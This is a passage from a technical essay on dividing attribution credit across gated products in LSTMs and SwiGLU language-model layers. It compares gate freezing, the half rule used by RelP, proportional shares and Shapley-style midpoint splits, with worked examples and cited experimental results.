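with $z_g$ the gate's reading, $z_s$ the signal's reading and $c$ a constant. A sigmoid is never zero, so the function vanishes only where $z_s = 0$. The nearest root therefore keeps the gate reading as it is and sets the signal reading to zero. Since the gate reading doesn't move, its first-order term is zero, and the signal gets all the credit that the expansion assigns.

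The expansion doesn't always assign the right total. Because tanh flattens out, for a signal reading of 2 the first-order term uses 2 where the network used tanh(2) = 0.96. Arras and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch, which disappears if the signal passes through a linear function or a ReLU. They add that a sigmoid on the signal would suggest a different rule. Their argument therefore depends on the shapes of the two functions as well as on the intuition about what gates are for.

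The same chapter proposes LSTM variants that are easier to explain. Their gates read only the network's own earlier outputs, not the new input, so credit can reach that input only through the signal. This design provides the separation between control and content that the intuition assumes. A gated MLP lacks this separation because both of its branches read the same vector.

### Testing the rule on sums and film reviews

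Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, tested signal-take-all on a task with a known right answer. Each input was a sequence of number pairs. Two randomly chosen positions carried a number in the first slot, and all other positions carried a random distractor in the second slot. The network had to add the two numbers in the first slot or, in a second task, subtract the later from the earlier. An LSTM with a single memory cell can learn either task. Arras and colleagues trained 50 such networks per task on sequences of 4 to 10 items and computed credits on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 items.

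If the credits are right, each of the two numbers should get credit in proportion to its value, with a negative sign for the number subtracted, and the distractors should get none. The table gives the correlation between credit and value, averaged over the 50 networks, and the share of total absolute credit that went to the two numbers.

| Rule | Addition: first number | Addition: second number | Addition: share of credit | Subtraction: first number | Subtraction: second number | Subtraction: share of credit |
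|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 99.995% | 99.995% | 99.95% | 98.5% | −99.3% | 99.3% |
| Equal shares | 29.0% | 51.5% | 54.1% | 7.7% | −28.9% | 42.3% |
| Shares in proportion to the two values | 0.8% | 10.1% | 18.1% | 3.1% | −8.4% | 15.0% |
| Gradient-times-input | 99.96% | 99.95% | 99.7% | 97.9% | −98.8% | 98.3% |
| Occlusion (set the item to zero) | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.8% | 99.0% | −69.0% | 25.4% |

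The results for equal shares varied considerably between networks. On addition, their standard deviations were 9 and 20 percentage points, compared with 0.002 for signal-take-all.

Signal-take-all clearly beat the rules that divide credit between gate and signal. Plain gradient-times-input did almost as well, although it would be expected to double-count every product. On addition, its credits for the two numbers also summed to nearly the right total. The gates in these small networks were probably saturated, so ordinary gradients barely flowed through them and already treated them as nearly fixed. An open SwiGLU gate has a slope near 1, so plain gradients can't be expected to work as well there.

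Equal shares also fail for a reason specific to recurrent networks. A number stored in memory is multiplied by a forget gate at each step, and equal shares assign half of the remaining credit to the gate each time. After ten steps, the direct path through the memory carries less than a thousandth of the original credit. This would explain why the second number, which arrives later and passes through fewer gates, had the stronger correlation in both tasks. In a transformer, credit can bypass the products through the residual stream, so the same dilution need not occur.

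A more serious limit is that the test confirms that a number gets the right credit, but doesn't establish whether an input that selects the number should get any. In the classic version of the task, each sequence contains explicit markers showing which numbers to add. Much like source P, a marker mainly controls what happens to other inputs. Arras and colleagues removed the markers because it was unclear how much credit they should get.

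Their second experiment used real text, with a bidirectional LSTM that sorts sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. They took sentences that the model had classified correctly, deleted up to three words from each, highest credit first, and measured how far accuracy fell. They scaled the results so that deleting random words scores 0 and deleting the words chosen by occlusion scores 100. Occlusion measures the drop in probability when a word is set to zero.

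| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 97 |
| Gradient-times-input | 66 |
| Shares in proportion to the two values | 15 |
| Equal shares | −3 |

Here freezing the gate did improve on plain gradients. Signal-take-all found almost the same words as occlusion, using one backward pass instead of a separate run for every word. Equal shares did no better than chance. The reverse test deleted the words with the lowest credit from sentences the model had got wrong, which should raise accuracy. Signal-take-all scored 49, gradient-times-input 31 and equal shares 3. Arras and colleagues repeated the deletions in a 2019 chapter with up to five words per sentence, and again found the sharing rules close to random.

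### Does the argument carry over to SwiGLU?

The Taylor argument works even better for the original gated linear unit of Dauphin and colleagues than for the LSTM. The unit's sigmoid is never zero and its linear branch doesn't flatten out, so the expansion attributes the whole product exactly to the linear branch.

SwiGLU breaks the argument because SiLU, unlike a sigmoid, passes through zero. The product $\mathrm{SiLU}(a)\cdot b$ vanishes wherever $b = 0$ and also wherever $a = 0$, so there are now two lines of roots, and different roots give different answers. For the P and Q neuron, with readings of 2 and 3, the calculation gives:

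| Root (gate reading, up reading) | Distance from (2, 3) | First-order credit to the gate | First-order credit to the up branch | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 3 | 0 | 5.28 | 0 |
| (0, 3) | 2 | 3.00 | 0 | 2.28 |
| (0, 0) | 3.61 | 0 | 0 | 5.28 |

The nearest root is (0, 3). Expanding there gives all of the assigned credit to the gate and none to the up branch, the reverse of signal-take-all. Expanding at (2, 0) leaves nothing unassigned, but that alone is not a reason to prefer it, because expanding at (0, 3) with the secant slope instead of the tangent also assigns exactly 5.28, all of it to the gate.

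"Nearest" is also an unstable criterion. Halving the neuron's up weights and doubling its output vector leaves the model's function unchanged, but the readings become 2 and 1.5. The nearest root is then (2, 0), so all the credit moves from the gate to the up branch. An LSTM product has only one line of roots, so no such rescaling can change which factor gets the credit.

The intuition that the gate controls and the up branch carries content is also weaker for SwiGLU. An LSTM gate lies between 0 and 1, so it can only let through a fraction of the signal. A SwiGLU gate can amplify the up reading (SiLU(4) is 3.93), and it reverses that reading's sign when the gate reading is negative. When the gate reading $a$ is large and positive, SiLU($a$) is close to $a$, so the neuron's output is close to the product $ab$, in which the two readings play the same role.

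Writing out SiLU in full shows how much of the LSTM argument survives:

$$h = \mathrm{sigmoid}(a)\cdot a\cdot b.$$

Only $\mathrm{sigmoid}(a)$ resembles an LSTM gate here. Signal-take-all, applied consistently, would freeze that factor and pass credit to $a\cdot b$. Freezing it is the same as using the secant slope, so the LSTM work supports the secant. But this doesn't determine how to divide credit between $a$ and $b$, since neither is a gate in the LSTM sense. The names "gate" and "up" make that choice look more settled than it is. A case for freezing the SwiGLU gate has to be based on how well freezing it works in language models.

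### Gate freezing in language models

The most complete application is by Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*. Golden freezes the SiLU branch of every gated MLP layer, the attention weights and the divisor in every normalisation step. For a given prompt, the whole network is then a linear function of its input embeddings. Its output vector is a sum with one matrix per input token,

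$$y = \sum_i J_i\,x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $J_i$ is the derivative of the output with respect to it, computed with the frozen terms held constant. Golden calls these matrices the detached Jacobian. For Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, the sum reproduced the actual output with a relative error of about one part in a million at single precision. (Golden freezes Gemma's GELU in the same way.) A revised text, Golden's *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, brings the error below $10^{-13}$ at double precision. Ordinary derivatives failed to reproduce the output, as Euler's theorem would lead one to expect for a network full of products.

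Golden then looked for the directions in which these matrices stretch their input most. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", a few directions dominated. On the output side they corresponded to words such as "most", which Llama 3.2 3B predicts next, and on the input side to words such as "bridge" and "Marin". The frozen values change with the input, so the matrices hold only for the prompt that produced them and are a poor guide to what the model would do with a different one.

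Freezing every up branch instead of the gates, with secant slopes at the gates, would reproduce the output just as exactly, and so would any weighted average of the two versions. The precision of the reconstruction is therefore not evidence for freezing the gate rather than the up branch. A small error confirms that the frozen network is linear and that the code is right. But the matrices would differ, since one version applies the up weights to the input and the other applies the gate weights, and the words that Golden decodes from them could differ too.

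The freezing argument may apply better to attention. An attention weight lies between 0 and 1, is never exactly zero, and multiplies a value vector that is linear in the layer's input, so each weight-times-value product has the form for which the Taylor argument works. Freezing attention weights has more theoretical support than freezing SwiGLU gates, even though the two look like the same operation in code.

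Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, freeze more. They hold the attention weights fixed and also each neuron's entire activation, so that neither factor of the product passes credit on by itself. They then divide the activation among the sources by a separate formula. If source $m$ adds $r_m$ to the neuron's reading, its share is

$$\alpha_m = \frac{e^{r_m}}{\sum_k e^{r_k}}.$$

The shares sum to 1, so the method conserves credit by construction. Its equations describe a neuron with one reading, but neurons in the Llama and Qwen models it was tested on have two, so applying the formula still requires choosing a branch. Using the gate reading would give P 4.65 and Q 0.63, while using the up reading would give P 0.25 and Q 5.03.

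This formula also gives credit to sources that contribute nothing, since $e^0 = 1$. If 98 such sources joined P and Q, P's share under the gate reading would fall from 88% to 7%, though the neuron's activation would stay the same. Even so, the formula did better than proportional division when Hong and colleagues compared them on Llama-2-7B-chat, using prompts about known facts. Proportional division splits each activation in proportion to the sources' contributions, which is closer to what a linear method does. Masking the top tenth of input tokens lowered the probability of the correct answer by 80.8% when the tokens were chosen with the formula, and by 59.4% when they were chosen with proportional division. The test only evaluates rankings of input tokens, so it doesn't show that the individual edges into a neuron are right. But it suggests that an exact linear decomposition doesn't guarantee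 finding the inputs that matter most.

Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, looked for the neurons in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B that hold the knowledge needed to answer a particular question. They scored each neuron by raising one branch from zero to its actual value and adding up the gradients of the correct answer's probability along the way. They could have used either branch, but chose the up branch because this identified better neurons in their trials.

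However, what they scored were nodes, and for a node the choice should hardly matter. If the gate branch stays at $g$ while the up branch rises from 0 to $u$, the activation rises from 0 to $gu$. Raising the gate branch while the up branch stays at $u$ takes the activation along the same route. In the notation of gradients,

$$u\cdot\frac{\partial P}{\partial u} = h\cdot\frac{\partial P}{\partial h} = g\cdot\frac{\partial P}{\partial g},$$

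where $P$ is the probability, and this equality holds at every point on the way. The difference that Chen and colleagues saw presumably came from some detail of the procedure, such as scaling the gate reading before SiLU instead of after it. Their preference for the up branch therefore says little about how to divide credit among the sources of a neuron.

### The sources that disappear

When the gate is frozen, a source that acts only by opening gates gets no credit. Ablating P takes the neuron's activation from 5.28 to 0, yet P's edge has a weight of zero, so any pruning step will remove it. Source R from the last section, which silences the neuron by adding −8 to the gate reading, also gets zero credit.

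Freezing the gate branch can select a circuit that doesn't reproduce the behaviour, even though the credits add up to 100%. Suppose the circuit graph keeps Q, which has all of the neuron's credit, and drops P. A faithfulness test then sets P to zero, along with everything else outside the circuit. The gate value becomes 0, so the neuron outputs 0 and Q's contribution is lost too. Freezing the up branch fails in the same way, because the circuit then keeps P and drops Q.

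In the "review" neuron example, freezing the gate gives credit to the source that favored the word and none to the source that indicated a verb was due. The graph can show why the neuron promotes "review" over other words, but not why it does so at this point in the sentence. For many questions about language models, such as why a model refuses one request and answers a similar one, a researcher may most want to know what switched a neuron on.

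In a whole network, the loss of credit is usually only partial. A component that opens one neuron's gate may also feed the up branch of another and get credit there. The film-review experiments suggest how this can work. When Arras and colleagues applied signal-take-all to two-word phrases such as "not good", which the model classed as negative, "not" got an average credit of 2.5 towards that class and "good" got −1.4. In phrases such as "very good", classed as very positive, "very" got 1.1 and "good" got 4.5. Words that modify other words kept some credit under a rule that gives gates none, because they also entered the network as signals. However, a circuit graph lists individual edges, and credit a source gets at one neuron doesn't restore its missing edge at another.

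## Dividing credit in fixed shares: the half rule

Freezing a branch removes the sources that act through it from the graph. The half rule keeps them by splitting a product's credit equally between the gate and up branches. P and Q then get 2.64 each, so both stay in the graph and their credits still sum to the activation of 5.28. Relevance patching (RelP), a method for tracing circuits in language models, uses this rule. The rule comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, the older method that the LSTM researchers were extending.

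### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, treats the output score as a fixed amount of credit and moves it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit hands on everything it holds, and each unit below adds up what it gets. Arras and colleagues compare this to Kirchhoff's first law, by which the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out. How a unit divides its credit depends on the type of layer. For a weighted sum $z_k = \sum_j x_j w_{jk}$, each input gets credit in proportion to its term,

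$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{x_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\,R_k,$$

usually with a small constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A unit that adds 2 and 3 therefore passes two fifths of its credit to one input and three fifths to the other. An activation function has only one input, which gets all the credit. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) calls this the identity rule. A product has two inputs but no sum, so it needs a rule of its own.

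### How RelP applies the rule

Attribution patching multiplies the change in a component's activation by a gradient. RelP keeps the change and replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues introduced the method under this name, while Arora and colleagues developed it concurrently and were the first to apply it to individual MLP neurons. Neither group needed separate LRP software, because an ordinary backward pass produces the right coefficients after four changes to the model's code:

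1. In each normalisation step, treat the divisor as a constant.
2. In each attention head, treat the attention pattern (the weights with which one position reads from the others) as a constant.
3. In each SiLU, treat sigmoid(a) as a constant.
4. At the product of gate and up, halve the gradient.

For a gated layer, steps 3 and 4 look like this in PyTorch:

```python
a = W_gate @ x
b = W_up @ x
g = a * sigmoid(a).detach()        # step 3: secant slope
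y = g * b
y = 0.5 * y + 0.5 * y.detach()     # step 4: half rule
out = W_down @ y
```

The line for step 4 doesn't change the value of `y`, because it adds a detached half of `y` to the other half. In the backward pass, no gradient passes through the detached half, so only half of the full gradient remains. This gives ½ · 2 · 0.881 · 3 = 2.64 for P and ½ · 3 · 1.762 = 2.64 for Q.

Step 3 is equivalent to the identity rule, because the secant slope passes the gate branch's credit to the gate reading unchanged.

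The backward pass gives one coefficient for each component. Arora and colleagues use these coefficients with paired prompts, and also with a zero reference because real text rarely comes with a matching counterfactual.

### Why the credits add up

Arora and colleagues prove that the four changes conserve credit from a zero reference. With the divisor and the attention pattern held constant, the normalisation and attention steps are linear. A linear function $f(x) = Jx$ has the same gradient $J$ everywhere, so gradient-times-input returns $Jx$, which is the output itself. The gated layer is still not linear after step 3. Writing $s$ for the frozen sigmoids, it is

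$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(s\odot W_{\text{gate}}x\odot W_{\text{up}}x\big),$$

which has degree 2 in $x$, so its credits sum to twice its output. Halving the gradient replaces the layer with the matrix

$$J = \tfrac12\,W_{\text{down}}\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\big[\mathrm{diag}(W_{\text{up}}x)\,W_{\text{gate}} + \mathrm{diag}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\,W_{\text{up}}\big],$$

and now $Jx = \mathrm{MLP}(x)$.

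Extending this to the whole network takes one more step. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so it acts on the stream as $I + J_i$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. If $x_0$ stacks the token embeddings and $w$ reads the metric off the final stream, then

$$m = w^{\mathsf T}(I+J_L)\cdots(I+J_1)\,x_0.$$

The credits of the token embeddings therefore sum to the metric, as do the credits of the stream's entries after any layer. Bias terms break this equality because they add to the output without coming from any source. In *MambaLRP*, similar changes brought the sums of credits close to the models' output scores, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to biases.

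Halving changes how credit through a gated neuron compares with credit that takes another route. It doesn't change the relative weights of edges into the same neuron, since it halves all of them. Suppose that component A adds 4 to the metric directly through the residual stream, while component B adds 3 by supplying both readings of a gated neuron. Without halving, B's credit would be 6 instead of 3, and B would rank above A. Credit would also double at each gated layer, so a path through ten of them would carry 1,024 times its proper credit.

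### From LSTMs to gated MLP layers

Arras and colleagues trace equal shares to *RUDDER* (2018), by Arjona-Medina and colleagues. *RUDDER* addresses reinforcement learning with rewards that arrive long after the actions that earned them. An LSTM learns to predict the total reward, and a method such as LRP divides the prediction among the earlier time steps. One appendix instead treats an LSTM's input gate as a fixed weight, which gives the signal all the credit, but warns that using gates without assigning them relevance "may lead to inconsistencies". Equal shares later did poorly in the LSTM tests by Arras and colleagues.

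The half rule came back into use with transformers. Early implementations of LRP for transformers skipped the MLP blocks and applied LRP only inside attention, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, so they did not have to handle gated neurons. But attention also multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) proposed new LRP rules for these operations in *AttnLRP*. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, write out the rule for products, which assigns half of the credit to each factor.

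*MambaLRP* applied the half rule to a SiLU gate. In a Mamba block, one factor is the output of the recurrent memory and the other is the SiLU of a linear reading. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues point out that freezing one factor would also conserve credit. To compare the two options, they progressively masked the input according to the credits and computed a faithfulness score, where higher is better. On film reviews, halving scored 1.978 and freezing the SiLU gate scored 1.577. With a vision model on ImageNet photographs, the scores were 4.715 and 3.592. They did not test freezing the memory branch, because that would discard the long-range information it carries. The comparison therefore favours halving only over freezing the SiLU gate, and in a block whose two factors differ more than those of a gated MLP.

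RelP splits credit equally at a gated neuron, but in attention it freezes the weights and gives all the credit to the values. Some evidence supports treating attention this way. You and colleagues masked one token at a time in BERT, an older language model, and compared each token's effect with its credit. On short film reviews, the correlation was 0.52 when they froze the attention weights and 0.22 when they used the rules from *AttnLRP*. On longer reviews, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. But the *AttnLRP* rules also pass credit back through the softmax, the function that turns scores into attention weights, and You and colleagues identify this step as a major source of error. Their results therefore support freezing attention weights but don't show that halving a product is a mistake.

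### Any fixed share conserves credit

Suppose the up branch gets a share $p$ of the product's credit and the gate branch gets $1-p$. A source that adds $a_i$ to the gate reading and $b_i$ to the up reading then gets

$$\mathrm{credit}_i = h\left[(1-p)\,\frac{a_i}{a} + p\,\frac{b_i}{b}\right].$$

The fractions $a_i/a$ sum to 1 over all sources, as do the fractions $b_i/b$, so the total is $h(1-p+p) = h$ for every $p$. Setting $p = ½$ gives the half rule, $p = 1$ freezes the gate, and $p = 0$ freezes the up branch with the secant slope. The table applies the formula to the P and Q neuron and to a variant in which P also supplies 1 of the 3 units in the up reading.

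| Share p to the up branch | P | Q | P, variant | Q, variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (up branch frozen) | 5.28 | 0 | 5.28 | 0 |
| ¼ | 3.96 | 1.32 | 4.40 | 0.88 |
| ½ (half rule) | 2.64 | 2.64 | 3.52 | 1.76 |
| ¾ | 1.32 | 3.96 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| 1 (gate frozen) | 0 | 5.28 | 1.76 | 3.52 |

Each pair of credits sums to 5.28, apart from rounding. The share can even fall outside the range from 0 to 1. With $p = 3$, Q would get 15.85 and P would get −10.57, which also conserves credit. Arora and colleagues prove that the half rule is one way to fix the doubling, but their proof would work equally well for any other fixed share. An experiment that compares the sum of the credits with the output score can't distinguish these rules either.

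The choice of $p$ matters only for sources that supply different fractions of the two readings. A source that supplies 30% of both gets 30% of the credit whatever $p$ is. With any fixed share, the credits for a source's parts also sum to the credit for the whole source. If P consists of two attention heads that add 4 and −2 to the gate reading, the half rule gives them 5.28 and −2.64, which sum to P's 2.64.

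A Taylor expansion doesn't settle the share either. You and colleagues describe the halves in *AttnLRP* as the result of one, whereas Arras and colleagues list equal shares among the rules for LSTM gates that do not follow from one. Much depends on where one expands the product and what one does with the constant term. Around the actual run, the expansion for nearby values $\tilde g$ and $\tilde u$ is

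$$\tilde g\,\tilde u \approx u\,\tilde g + g\,\tilde u - gu.$$

At the actual values, the first two terms are $h$ each and the constant is $-h$. Splitting the constant equally between the factors gives each $h/2$ of the credit. Assigning all of it to the gate gives the gate zero credit and the up branch $h$, which is the signal-take-all rule. Other splits of the constant produce every other value of $p$.

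Rezaei Jafari and colleagues give a reason that does single out one half: halving better preserves the direction of the gradient. For a gated neuron with a frozen sigmoid $s$, the coefficients that a share of $p$ assigns to the layer's input are

$$s\big[(1-p)\,b\,w_{\text{gate}} + p\,a\,w_{\text{up}}\big].$$

The gradient of $s\,a\,b$ is $s[\,b\,w_{\text{gate}} + a\,w_{\text{up}}]$. Unless the gate and up vectors are parallel or one of the readings is zero, the fixed-share credit points the same way as this gradient only when $p = ½$. But it isn't obvious why credit measured from zero should follow the gradient, which describes small changes. This gradient also holds the sigmoid frozen. At a gate reading of −2, the true slope of SiLU is negative and the frozen one is positive, so the half rule preserves a direction that is wrong even for small changes in the gate.

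### Why not divide by size?

If gate and up need not get equal shares, one might let the larger factor take more. Arras and colleagues tested such a rule on LSTMs, with shares of

$$\frac{g}{g+u}\ \text{for the gate}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{u}{g+u}\ \text{for the signal}.$$

For the P and Q neuron, $g = 1.762$ and $u = 3$, so the gate would get 37% and the up branch 63%.

In a SwiGLU layer, however, the size of the up branch is arbitrary. Multiplying a neuron's up weights by a number $c$ and dividing its down weights by $c$ leaves the model's function unchanged but changes the proportional shares. The table gives credits in units of the neuron's original activation.

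| c | Up branch u | Gate's share | Credit to P | Credit to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 85% | 4.52 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 3 | 37% | 1.96 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 30 | 6% | 0.29 | 4.99 |
| −1 | −3 | −142% | −7.52 | 12.80 |

Choosing $c$ can move nearly all of the credit from one source to the other. Flipping the sign of the up and down weights makes P's credit negative, and at $c = -0.587$ the denominator is zero, so the shares are undefined. A version of the rule with absolute values gives the same shares after the sign flip, but they still change with scale. The problem is less severe in an LSTM, where the sigmoid and the tanh fix the sizes of gate and signal, though the proportional rule did badly there as well.

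Fixed shares pass this test because the formula for $\mathrm{credit}_i$ uses each source's fraction of a reading, which doesn't change when all the up weights are multiplied by $c$. The objection therefore rules out proportional division but gives no reason to prefer one half to any other fixed share.

### Are the gate and up branches symmetric?

The remaining argument for one half is symmetry. If nothing distinguishes the two factors, they should get equal credit. After step 3 the neuron computes $s\,a\,b$, and swapping $a$ and $b$ doesn't change the result. But this symmetry comes partly from step 3, because the real neuron multiplies three numbers, $\mathrm{sigmoid}(a)$, $a$ and $b$, and the first two come from the gate reading.

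With three factors, "half each" is ambiguous because the credits depend on the order of multiplication. You and colleagues show this with the product 2 · 3 · 4 = 24. If a network first multiplies 2 by 3, halving at each step gives the three numbers credits of 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, the credits are 12, 6 and 6. They confirmed the effect in two small image classifiers that had the same weights and computed the same function, but multiplied their matrices in a different order. The two sets of credits had a correlation of only 0.79.

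If the sigmoid passes its credit to the gate reading under the identity rule, the same calculation for a gated neuron gives the following shares.

| Treatment of the three factors | Gate reading | Up reading |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply sigmoid(a) by a first, then by b | ½ | ½ |
| Multiply a by b first, then by sigmoid(a) | ¾ | ¼ |
| Multiply sigmoid(a) by b first, then by a | ¾ | ¼ |
| Give each factor one third | ⅔ | ⅓ |
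| Freeze sigmoid(a), then halve (RelP) | ½ | ½ |

Freezing the sigmoid removes the ambiguity, since a constant gets no credit wherever it appears in the product, but this leaves the factor most like a switch with no credit. If the sigmoid's contribution belongs to the gate reading, there is a case for giving the gate more than half, while the argument from LSTMs supports giving it less.

Whether the branches are symmetric also depends on the kind of change. Setting either reading to zero makes the activation zero, with or without a frozen sigmoid, so by this measure the branches are equally necessary. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, also gives them equal shares when the reference is zero. The branches are not symmetric under partial changes unless the gate is wide open. Doubling the up reading always doubles the activation, but doubling the gate reading multiplies it by 2.23 when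 that reading is 2 and cuts it by 70% when it is −2.

Equal shares are therefore a reasonable measure of how much of an activation each branch accounts for, compared with having no activation at all. They are less useful for predicting what would happen if a source changed. For example, source R holds a gate shut at −6. Its credit under the half rule is ½ · (−8) · 0.0025 · 3 = −0.03, because the frozen sigmoid scales down everything that passes through the neuron, but removing R would raise the activation by 5.33. The half rule gives R an edge, which freezing the gate does not, but almost any pruning threshold would delete that edge.

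### The undercount between two prompts

RelP's equations, as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues state them, compare two prompts, and there the proof of conservation no longer applies. The proof establishes that $Jx = f(x)$ for the matrix $J$ from the actual run. With a reference $x'$, the estimated change is

$$J(x-x') = f(x) - Jx',$$

which is right only if $Jx' = f(x')$. But $J$ contains the readings from the actual run, and on the reference prompt the readings are different.

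For a single product the error is easy to calculate. Write $g'$ and $u'$ for the branch values on the reference prompt, with the other symbols as before. The half rule estimates the change in $h$ as $\tfrac12(u\,\Delta g + g\,\Delta u)$. The true change is $u\,\Delta g + g\,\Delta u - \Delta g\,\Delta u$. Subtracting the estimate from the truth leaves

$$\tfrac12(u\,\Delta g + g\,\Delta u) - \Delta g\,\Delta u = \tfrac12\,(u'\,\Delta g + g'\,\Delta u).$$

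In the earlier example, where $g$ rises from 1 to 2 and $u$ from 3 to 4, the half rule gives ½(4 · 1 + 2 · 1) = 3, but the product actually rises by 5. The shortfall is ½(3 · 1 + 1 · 1) = 2, which matches the formula. It is zero only when the reference values are zero or the two terms cancel, as when one branch doubles and the other falls to zero.

The relative undercount is largest when the prompts are most alike. The next table adds the half rule to the earlier comparison, in which both branches change by the same fraction of their actual values.

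| Change in each branch | True change in h | Plain gradients | Half rule | Half rule divided by truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.99% | 2% | 1% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 19% | 20% | 10% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 75% | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |
| 100% (zero reference) | 100% | 200% | 100% | 1 |

For changes smaller than 50%, plain gradients are more accurate than the half rule. At exactly 50%, their errors are equal in size and opposite in sign, and above 50% the half rule is more accurate. If only one branch differs between the prompts, the half rule gives exactly half of the true change.

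No other fixed share avoids the problem. In the example, freezing the gate gives 2 and freezing the up branch gives 4, so any share between 0 and 1 gives an estimate between 2 and 4. Reaching 5 would require $p = -½$, and a different pair of prompts would need a different value. More generally, if both branches are positive on the reference prompt and both grow, the true change exceeds both frozen estimates, so every share between 0 and 1 underestimates it.

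The undercount can change how components rank, because it affects only credit that passes through gated neurons and compounds from layer to layer. This matters because researchers usually build a circuit from the highest-scoring components. Suppose that, between two similar prompts, component A changes the metric by 2 through the residual stream and component B changes it by 3 through one gated neuron. Under the half rule, A scores 2 and B scores about 1.5, which reverses their order. A second gated neuron on the path would reduce B's score to about 0.75. By contrast, the earlier example measured from a zero reference, and there halving was needed to rank A and B correctly.

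This affects the node scores that Arora and colleagues compute from pairs of prompts, except those for neurons in the last MLP layer. It doesn't affect their edge weights, because the formula multiplies by the source's whole activation, which amounts to using a zero reference. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that RelP matched activation patching more closely than ordinary gradients did on paired prompts, including in Qwen2 and Gemma2 models, which have gated layers. But RelP also changes how credit passes through normalisation, attention and activation functions, so its overall accuracy doesn't show whether halving helped.

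One could keep the first three changes and drop the halving when the prompts are similar. If the P and Q neuron has readings of 1.9 and 2.9 on the reference prompt and 2 and 3 on the actual one, the true change is 0.492. RelP's rules give an estimate of 0.220, or 0.440 without the halving. For prompts that differ more, dropping the halving brings back the overcount. Dividing the change exactly requires the values of both branches on both prompts, whereas the half rule uses a coefficient from the actual run alone.

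## Shares that depend on a reference: Shapley values and integrated gradients

Two rules from cost-sharing theory use both reference and actual values, so they can exactly divide up the change from one prompt to another. The Shapley value switches the factors from their reference values to their actual values one at a time, in every possible order, while integrated gradients move them all together in small steps.

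### The Shapley value of two factors

In cooperative game theory, a group of players earns a joint payoff, and the Shapley value divides it among them. A coalition is any subset $S$ of the $n$ players, and $v(S)$ is its payoff. In the version that Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call Baseline Shapley, $v(S)$ is the model's output when the members of $S$ have their actual values and everyone else has a reference value. If the players join in a random order, a player's credit is the average amount by which its arrival changes the output:

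$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\,\subseteq\,N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before player $i$. Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule with four properties, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state as follows:

- **Efficiency:** the credits sum to the whole payoff, here $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$. This is conservation.
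- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every coalition get equal credit.
- **Dummy:** a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing.
- **Linearity:** the credits for a weighted sum of two payoffs are the weighted sums of the credits for each.

The proof of uniqueness also gives a quick way to calculate Shapley values. Any payoff can be written as a sum of terms $c_T$, one for each set $T$ of players, where $c_T$ is included only when every member of $T$ is present. By the dummy property, players outside $T$ get no share of $c_T$, and by symmetry and efficiency, the members of $T$ split it equally. By linearity, a player's Shapley value is the sum of its shares.

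For a gated neuron with the gate and up branches as players, there are three terms. With primes for the reference values, the gate alone adds $\Delta g\,u'$, the up branch alone adds $g'\,\Delta u$, and the interaction term is $\Delta g\,\Delta u$. Each branch keeps its own term and takes half of the interaction:

$$\Delta g\,u' + \tfrac12\Delta g\,\Delta u = \Delta g\,\bar u, \qquad g'\,\Delta u + \tfrac12\Delta g\,\Delta u = \bar g\,\Delta u,$$

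where a bar marks the average of the two runs. Adding the two gives the midpoint identity,

$$\Delta(gu) = \Delta g\cdot\bar u + \bar g\cdot\Delta u,$$

which is exact for any reference. In the earlier example, $g$ rises from 1 to 2 and $u$ from 3 to 4. If the gate moves first, it adds 3, because the up branch is still at 3, and the up branch then adds 2. If the up branch moves first, it adds 1 and the gate then adds 4. On average, the gate gets 3.5 and the up branch 1.5, which sum to the true change of 5. Plain gradients gave 6 and the half rule 3.

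Rescaling the neuron doesn't affect these credits, because multiplying the up weights by $c$ multiplies both $\bar u$ and $\Delta u$ by $c$, and dividing the output weights by $c$ cancels this. With this identity, we also don't need to decide whether sigmoid(a) is a third factor, since the sigmoid is part of the function and not a player. From a zero reference, the gate and up readings of the P and Q neuron get 2.64 each, however one orders the multiplications.

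### The midpoint split in a study of truth directions

Vicidomini applied this identity to gated layers in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*. The study uses pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." At each layer, it records the residual stream at the final full stop and finds the main direction in which the true and false versions differ. The AUC, the probability that a random true sentence scores higher than a random false one, measures how well this direction separates unseen true sentences from false ones.

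In most of the 14 small models, the MLP layer just after the best-separating layer wrote towards the false side. To find out which branch was responsible, Vicidomini projected the layer's output onto the truth direction $v_1$ and split the difference between the two sentences:

$$w\cdot(\Delta g\odot\bar u) + w\cdot(\bar g\odot\Delta u), \qquad w = W_{\text{down}}^{\mathsf T}v_1.$$

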